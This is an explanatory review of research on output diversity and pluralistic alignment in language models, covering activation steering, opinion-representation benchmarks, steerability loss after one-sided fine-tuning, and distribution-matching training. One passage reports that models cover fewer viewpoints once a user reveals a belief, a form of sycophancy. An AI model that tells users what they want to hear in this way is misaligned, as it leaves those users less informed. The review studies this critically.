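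Three studies from 2026 measured variety, and their results differ. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two sizes of OLMo-2 towards unwanted traits, such as toxicity and flattery, so that the text could train programs to detect them. They tested four ways of making the steering vector at ten strengths, using a hundred prompts for each combination. Stronger steering consistently made the answers less varied, and coherence fell too. Moderately steered text was the best training data, but only 41 of 136 settings produced better data than prompting did.

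One would expect this from adding the same vector to every answer. But Deshpande and colleagues measured repetition in wording across different prompts, so the result is mainly evidence of a more uniform voice. They did not test whether repeated answers to a single prompt became more alike. Their study also concerned toxicity, which is not a writing style.

Steering worked better when the trait was originality. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for ten words as unrelated to each other as possible, then made a vector for each model by contrasting its best and worst answers. Before steering, a model's ten most common words made up 25.5 percent of its output on average, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common in all three model families. Steering lowered the share to 18.9 percent and raised the effective number of words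 by about 50 percent.

The same vectors had a smaller effect on longer answers. They reduced the average similarity between a model's answers by 6.6 percent when it suggested unusual uses for an object and by 3 percent when it invented game-show challenges. Human raters did not reliably find the steered answers more original.

Schapiro and colleagues had more success with a different method, which permanently enlarges the weights that matter more for prompts like "Surprise me" than for prompts like "Be precise". Raters found the modified model's answers more original and surprising, but the uses it suggested were less practical, and its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by about 3 points.

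A third approach replaces the fixed vector with several that change as the model writes. In *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering*, Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) describe ordinary steering as "designed for convergence, not divergence". *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (2025) makes the same criticism. Zhu and Cheung's method, STARS, generates several answers at once. At every token, it gives each answer its own vector, at right angles to the others, and chooses the vectors to spread the hidden states as widely as possible.

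The measure of spread is the volume that the hidden states span. For two states of length 1, this is the area of a parallelogram, which is 0.17 if the angle between them is 10 degrees and 1 if it is 90 degrees. If $H$ holds the hidden states as columns and $V$ the steering vectors, the method looks for the $V$ that maximises

$$\det\big((H+V)^\top (H+V)\big)$$

with every vector in $V$ kept at the same fixed length. An exact search would be too slow to run at every token, so STARS takes a single approximate step.

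Zhu and colleagues had small models propose scientific ideas, four at a time, and an AI judge scored each set out of 10 for how many different ideas it contained. At a temperature of 0.2, STARS raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 2.7 to 5.1. Raising the temperature to 1 without STARS did slightly more, bringing the score to 5.4, and adding STARS at that temperature raised it only to 5.8.

The gains looked much larger when models wrote tests for computer programs. With Qwen3-1.7B at a temperature of 1, twenty tests covered 60 percent of a program's lines without STARS and 91 percent with it. The share of tests that ran at all also rose from 12 to 42 percent, so the better coverage may come as much from working tests as from more varied ones. Zhu and colleagues did not try the method on stories or essays, where a wider spread in the hidden states could produce new ideas or only new wording.

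## Restoring a range of viewpoints

A model can vary its wording, plots and tone and still take the same position on every contested question. Widening its range of positions is a separate task, which starts with finding out whose opinions the model expresses by default.

### Whose opinions the default reflects

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) introduced a way to measure whose views language models express, by comparing their answers to opinion poll questions with those of the American public and of groups within it. A model is representative of a group if its default answers are distributed like the group's, and steerable if it can imitate that distribution when prompted. Tuning on human feedback, which is supposed to bring models closer to people, seemed to move them further from American opinion. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization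 Properties* (Jo, 2026) describes the tuned models in that study as left-leaning.

Those models are long out of date, but Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, report a similar lean. They collected 719 political questions from Pew Research Center surveys, choosing ones on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans gave opposite answers. Before any further training, the model they tested took the liberal side on 82 percent of the questions set aside for testing. This figure counts only the likelier answer to each question, so it doesn't distinguish a slight lean from a firm one.

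### How many views fit in one answer

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three kinds of pluralism, two of which were mentioned earlier. Overton pluralism means giving all reasonable views within one answer. Distributional pluralism means giving different views across many answers, in the same proportions as in some population. The third kind, steerable pluralism, means that a model faithfully takes on whichever perspective it is told to.

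Lake and colleagues found Overton pluralism in a chat model's answers to yes-or-no questions, but most debates have more than two sides. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore let people define the sides.

The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions, on subjects from gun control to religion and family life. For each question, participants wrote their own view, voted on statements by other participants, and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight chat models' answers represented their perspective. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group rates it at least 4 on average, and the answer's coverage is the share of viewpoints it covers.

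Participants held six viewpoints on gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, the wish for stricter laws, held by 61 percent of participants, and a mixed position, held by 5 percent. Its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by the share of participants who held it raises the score to 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the viewpoints, possibly because a balanced answer leaves every group feeling only partly represented.

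The table shows average scores over all the questions.

| | Viewpoints count equally | Viewpoints weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Covering a single viewpoint per question (the largest, in the weighted column) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best model (DeepSeek V3) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Covering every viewpoint that any of the eight models covered | 0.69 | 0.77 |

An answer that satisfied only the largest group would beat seven of the eight models on the weighted score. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group often disagree about whether an answer represents their shared view, which makes an average of 4 hard to reach. The last row suggests that reading several models' answers covers more viewpoints than reading one. It doesn't show that the models have different opinions, because eight answers from a single model might have covered as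 many.

The maximum score of 1 may not be a sensible goal. About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm divided them into as many as 19 groups. On the question about gay conversion, each additional viewpoint a model covered added one person, or about 1.6 percent of participants. The unweighted score counts that person's view as much as the largest group's. People also approved of 49 percent of the statements written by members of other groups, so some viewpoints overlap a good deal.

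The models' rankings depended on the subject. o4-mini came first on the 15 political questions but scored below average on the other 45, while DeepSeek V3 did the reverse. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how people would rate three newer models on the political questions. The predicted scores were 0.35 for Grok-4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. The same method had overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 0.10, so only the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the other two looks large enough to be meaningful.

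Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with people's ratings of political slant from an earlier study. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to be rated as more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. They see a possible trade-off, because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views. With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

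Another limitation of coverage is that a model can raise it simply by listing more views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people support or regard as defensible. If people hold four views and a model gives eight, including all four, its coverage is 100 percent but its validity is 50 percent.

The range of views can also shrink during a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's free-form responses into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer includes. Models covered fewer of the claims once the user had revealed a belief. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. As a result, people who state an opinion may see less of the other side than people who don't.

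### Training a model towards one side

A narrow default would matter less if users could always get another view by asking for it. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training a model towards one view makes it worse at expressing others on request.

They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, which GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each question offers two reasonable actions, which represent opposite ends of one of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. One choice is between planning a trip in detail and leaving it flexible, which reflects a person's tolerance of uncertainty. Others are between deferring to a team leader and speaking up, or between individual and group goals.

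For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, making twelve copies in all. They trained on 1,417 questions and kept 1,536 for testing, including every question about work and family. At intervals during training they ran three tests:

- For the default, the model chose between the two actions with no further guidance.
- For steerability, the prompt described one end of the dimension as a principle and told the model to follow it without exception. A question counted as a success only if the model followed both ends when told to.
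- For recognition, the model had to identify which action fitted a stated principle, whatever it would choose itself. Again it had to be right for both ends.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1, averaged over the twelve copies. The last column concerns a repair described below. For the last two rows, an AI judge rated the model's free-form answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is fully on the trained side (second-to-last row) or the requested side (last row).

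| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Written answers, default | 4.0 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Written answers, told which side to take | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 |

Dierking and colleagues call the first change default collapse and the second steerability loss. Both happened early in training. Steerability had fallen to 27 percent after 48 of more than 1,300 steps. Results on work and family, which were not among the training topics, were nearly the same as results on the topics that were, so the models had learned a general preference and not just a set of answers. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 showed the same pattern.

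The effect was smaller in written answers. When Dierking and colleagues told the trained models to argue for the opposite side, the average score fell from 6.3 to 5.1, which is still clearly on the requested side. Yet the same models almost never chose that side's action from a list of two. Training had used only multiple-choice questions, so it may have damaged the models' ability to choose between listed options more than their ability to argue a case. For someone who wants help with a speech, the written score is more relevant.

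RLHF and DPO also caused both effects, and a weaker penalty (lower β) did more damage. With RLHF, the default favoured the trained side on 52 percent of questions at β = 0.2, 90 percent at β = 0.02 and 92 percent at β = 0.001. With DPO, the default collapsed at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80 percent at β = 2 and fell below 25 percent at β = 0.05. The paper uses the inverse of β, so the β values here are converted.

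Written answers after RLHF did not follow this pattern. They became less steerable as training went on, but the models with the weakest penalty (β = 0.001) ended up the most steerable, scoring 5.4 compared with 4.3 at β = 0.1. A developer therefore can't assume that a stronger penalty will preserve a model's ability to argue other views.

The researchers also added disagreement by reversing the preference on some training questions. Reversing it on a quarter of them made almost no difference. At β = 0.001, the default still favoured the majority's side on 93 percent of questions, because the reward model had learned to score that side higher on nearly all of them. With a 55/45 split, the default favoured the majority's side on 70 percent. The RLHF formula predicts that majorities will be amplified, but part of the amplification here came from the reward model, which treated a three-to-one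 majority almost as a unanimous one.

Developers combine many objectives when they train commercial models, whereas Dierking and colleagues trained theirs towards one end of one cultural dimension. They say that their set-up is not meant to describe deployed models, and they ran each configuration only once. The experiment shows that steerability loss can happen and what drives it, but not how much of it occurs in ChatGPT or Claude.

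*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. In many of the tasks, a model had to predict a person's next answer from several of that person's earlier ones. The chat version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. On eight tests of general ability, where each question has one right answer, the chat versions did better more often than worse.

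Much of the damage is overconfidence. When predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, Gemma's base version was right 42.1 percent of the time and its chat version 40.4 percent. But the base version typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 22 percent, while the chat version gave it less than 2 percent because it put almost all the probability on its top prediction.

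### Can't or won't

A model that fails to take the other side might be refusing, or it might no longer be able to identify what the other side would choose. Dierking and colleagues designed the recognition test to distinguish these two cases. A model that recognises the action the other side would choose but doesn't choose it is refusing. In most failures on CDEval, the model also failed to recognise the action.

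They then tried to repair the collapsed Llama models through recognition tuning, which is ordinary SFT on questions about which of two actions fits a stated principle. The questions cover both ends of the dimension and present the actions in both orders. The model is never trained to act on the principle. As the table shows, steerability rose from 0.9 to 95 percent, above its level before the collapse, while the default stayed on the trained side for 90 percent of questions.

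The tuning did not work equally well in all twelve models. In one, the default fell to 35 percent, so the tuning undid what the developer had trained. On average, only 87 percent of the written answers were usable, and in one model only 21 percent were. The recognition and steering prompts also use similar wording, so the models may partly have learned to handle that kind of prompt, as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge.

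A second experiment casts doubt on the explanation that models lose steerability because they can no longer recognise the other side's answer. The researchers used the Pew questions to train models towards the majority view of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46 to 31 percent, but recognition, which should also have fallen under that explanation, rose from 13 to 33 percent. The two measures again moved in opposite directions when the researchers repeated the experiment with atheists and Protestants. Recognition tuning still worked, raising steerability to 66 percent on the political questions and 78 percent on the religious ones, while the default stayed at about 90 percent.

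The practical result is therefore better supported than the theory behind it. A developer may be able to keep a chosen default and restore much of the model's steerability with a small amount of extra training. Users could then get other views with a prompt alone, which steering vectors don't allow.

### Adding a target mix to the objective

Recognition tuning leaves the default narrow. To widen it, Dierking and colleagues propose that the developer choose a target mix of views and add it to the RLHF objective. Write $p_\pi(s \mid x)$ for the share of the model's answers to prompt $x$ that express view $s$, and $q(s \mid x)$ for the share the developer wants. With λ as the weight on the new penalty, the objective is

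$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}_x(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, q) \Big]$$

Their main theorem describes the ideal model for a single prompt, assuming that every answer expresses exactly one view. If answer $y$ expresses view $s$, then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{p^*(s)}{p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)}, \qquad p^*(s) \propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-a}\, q(s)^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\lambda}{\beta + \lambda}$$

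Here $\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ is the ideal model without the new penalty, and $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ is its mix of views. The first formula multiplies the probabilities of all answers that express the same view by the same number, so the penalty changes how often each view appears but not the relative probabilities of answers within a view.

The proof uses the fact that maximising the RLHF objective is the same as minimising the KL divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$. This divergence splits into two parts, one for the mix of views and one for the choice of answers within each view. The new penalty depends only on the mix, so it doesn't change the best choice of answers within each view. The best mix $p$ minimises $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, and the solution is the weighted geometric average in the second formula.

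Suppose raters prefer one of two views by 60 to 40, the reference model gives both equally often, and β is 0.1. The developer wants the model to reflect the raters' split. The table shows how often the ideal model gives the majority view.

| Weight λ on the target | Majority view |
|---|---|
| 0 (standard RLHF) | 98% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 10 | 61% |

As β approaches zero, the minority view disappears in standard RLHF. With the new penalty, the odds between the two views instead approach the target odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$, where Δ is the reward gap between the best answers on each side. In this example, the majority view levels off at 69 percent with λ = 1, but would reach 99 percent with λ = 0.1. The penalty therefore ensures that the minority view survives, but a small λ can leave very little of it.

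Soft preference learning and preference matching, the changed penalties discussed earlier, base the mix of views on the raters' preferences. This method lets the developer set that mix separately, so the reward can favour clear answers while the target determines the mix of opinions. It also counts views instead of texts, so a view that can be phrased in many ways gets no extra weight in the target.

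The training method, stance-distribution matching, approximates this. A language model judges which prompts involve the chosen dimension, and the penalty applies only to those. The model in training writes eight answers to each prompt, and a second judge places each answer on a scale from 1 to 7 between the two ends of the dimension. The program tracks the positions of roughly the last 256 answers. The bonus for each new answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio between its position's target share and that position's recent share. An answer gains 1.6 if its position should make up 25 percent of answers but has recently made up only 5 percent, and loses 1.4 if its position should make up 10 percent but has made up 40 percent.

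The running record combines all relevant prompts, so the model can meet the target without varying its answer to any single question. For example, it could always recommend deferring to a boss and always recommend challenging a teacher. Dierking and colleagues defend this as the more natural goal, since users see a mix of views across the many questions they ask. But everyone who asks about bosses would get the same advice. The theorem also doesn't cover this version, because it treats each prompt separately.

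Dierking and colleagues tested the method in two preliminary runs, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT. In the first, the reward favoured competitive achievement, and the target was an even split on whether to accept authority. The model's default probability of choosing the rewarded side rose from 43 to 97 percent, while the divergence from the target on authority fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the reward favoured indulgence over restraint, and the target concerned individualism. The divergence fell less, from 1.12 to 0.67, because many questions involved both dimensions and the reward conflicted with the target. They did not test whether the models also became more steerable.

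Both targets assigned no share to the middle of the scale, where the judge puts answers that give real weight to both sides, so the training discouraged the kind of answer that Overton pluralism requires. A different target could allow such answers, but a developer can't aim for more one-sided answers in varied proportions and more balanced answers at the same time.

### Learning from many people's answers

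Another approach is to train on the answers of many people, so that the range of views comes from the data. Sorensen and colleagues compiled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including surveys, ratings by individuals, poems and random numbers. Their method, Spectrum Tuning, starts from a base model and works as follows:

1. Pick a task, such as one person's answers to a survey, and put its description first.
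2. Add several question-and-answer pairs from that task in random order.
3. Train the model to predict the answers only, ignoring errors on the description and the questions.
4. In a fifth of cases, leave out the description and don't train on the first answer, which the model would have no way to predict.
5. Go through the data once, so that the model doesn't memorise it.

When the model predicts a person's first answer, it has only the description to go on, so it does best by matching its probabilities to how often people who fit that description would give each answer. Each further answer provides more information about this particular person, and the model does best by narrowing its predictions accordingly. The training therefore rewards both a broad default and the ability to adapt to an individual.

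The researchers tested this on sources that the models had not seen in training. They measured how far each model's probabilities were from the real distribution of answers, with 0 being a perfect match. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions, Gemma's base version scored 0.094, its chat version 0.270 and the Spectrum-tuned version 0.077. Across 21 comparisons with the base model, Spectrum Tuning did better in 10, about the same in 10 and worse in one. It mostly matched the base model at adapting to individuals, so it avoids the damage of ordinary post-training more than it adds a new ability.

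The base models assigned only about half their probability to valid answers, while the Spectrum-tuned models assigned over 90 percent. On 22 tasks with many correct answers, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma gave about 40 different valid answers in 100 attempts, and the other two versions each averaged no more than about 6.

When Sorensen and colleagues kept the format and amount of training the same but used tasks with one right answer, the models matched human distributions less well (0.111 on average, compared with 0.086). This supports the earlier evidence that SFT doesn't have to narrow a model's outputs if its examples are varied.

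Spectrum-tuned models are worse assistants, however. They score below chat versions on general ability and often ignore specific instructions, such as a request for a five-word answer. The researchers suggest that giving the best single answer and covering a range of answers may conflict so much that developers need separate models for them.

Jo used a more direct method, fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model on the share of people who chose each answer in Pew surveys. One question was how much priority the government should give to education spending. Of the respondents, 54 percent called it a top priority, 34 percent called it important but not a top priority, 8 percent called it a lower priority, and 4 percent opposed it. The loss is lowest when the model gives the options these probabilities.

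On unseen questions, the average distance from the public's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. This distance, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much probability would have to move and how far, so confusing "top priority" with "should not be done" increases it more than confusing two neighbouring options. Raising the temperature to the best single value reduced the distance only to 0.17, partly because temperature can't correct the model's ranking of the options.

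The training carried over to other topics only when opinions on them were related, as with politics and trust in institutions. The model also lost its creative abilities on unrelated tasks after Jo trained it to match answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess what 100 people said. The model is tiny by current standards, and larger ones may be less affected. Neither of Jo's experiments shows that a model would express the same range of opinions in an essay.

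### Combining several community models

In 2024, Feng, Park and colleagues proposed a different approach, Modular Pluralism, which uses several community models that each simulate one part of the population and passes their outputs to a main model. To match a population's opinions, the system weights each community model by the size of its group. For example, if a model representing Democrats shows 80 percent support for a proposal and one representing Republicans shows 30 percent, the combined support is 55 percent when the groups are equal in size.

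This method lets a developer add a missing group without retraining the main model. But as Jo points out, it assumes that each community model represents its group well, which is hard to test because a correct total can hide large errors. For example, if the Democratic model always supported a proposal and the Republican model always opposed it, the total would be 50 percent, which might be close to the truth even though both models exaggerated their group's views.

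Its evaluation also doesn't show whether people in each community would feel that the answers represented them. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Feng and colleagues checked whether answers contained values from an existing list and asked judges which of two answers was more pluralistic.

### Who chooses the mix

All these methods require someone to decide which views count and how often they should appear. With stance-distribution matching, the developer sets the proportions explicitly, and Dierking and colleagues leave the question of how to choose them to future work. With Spectrum Tuning, the choice is whose answers to include in the data. Even a developer who matches public opinion must decide which public to match. A model that reflected American views on gun control would misrepresent the views of most other countries.

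Standard RLHF also produces some mix of views, which depends on the raters, the reference model and β, but nobody has to state or defend that mix. An explicit target gives a company an obvious way to promote the opinions it likes, but if the company publishes the target, outsiders can at least object to it.

Standards other than population shares are possible. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count all viewpoints equally in their main score, because Overton pluralism requires it, but offer the weighted score for cases with many rare views. Jo notes that a developer might prefer a target based on an ideal such as fairness. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that any list of reasonable views depends on who proposed them and who judged them defensible, and suggests separate lists for different groups instead of one that everyone must accept.

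Balance is hardest to get right on factual questions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, as quoted by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, counts as reasonable any answer "with which significant swaths of the population would agree". Taken literally, this definition would include popular falsehoods. If a quarter of people believed that vaccines cause autism, a model that matched public opinion would tell a quarter of its users that they do, and a model that listed every common view would present the claim as one side of a debate.

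Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by choosing questions that facts can't settle. Real requests often mix factual questions with questions of value. Someone who asks whether a country should tax carbon is asking partly about the climate and partly about who should pay. A model could state the evidence on the first and give a range of views on the second, but it would have to separate them reliably. The relevance judge in stance-distribution matching doesn't separate them, since it checks only whether people at the two ends of a dimension would answer differently.

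Dierking and colleagues give reasons to accept a fairly narrow default, as long as users can override it. An assistant may suggest recipes with meat, but should stop once it learns that the user is vegan. They argue that if models were perfectly steerable, many disputes over values would become a matter of giving the model the right context. A predictable default also has an advantage over distributional pluralism, under which two people who ask the same question may get opposite advice by chance.

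The weakness of this position is that people often give no context. Dierking and colleagues themselves regard steerability as necessary but not sufficient, because in most uses nobody tells the model which principle applies. Users also can't ask for a view they have never heard of, so they see only the default. When users reveal what they think, models seem to leave out other views, which makes the models more agreeable but doesn't make users better informed.

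The best kind of pluralism also depends on the task. A student learning about gun control is probably best served by an answer that covers several views, and a speechwriter by a model that argues one side well. A researcher simulating a survey needs answers that match the proportions of views in the surveyed population. A single default can't serve all three, but a steerable model could if each user said what they wanted. Sorensen and colleagues ask whether companies can offer models this steerable and still enforce safety limits, since a model that can adopt any perspective can also adopt a harmful one.
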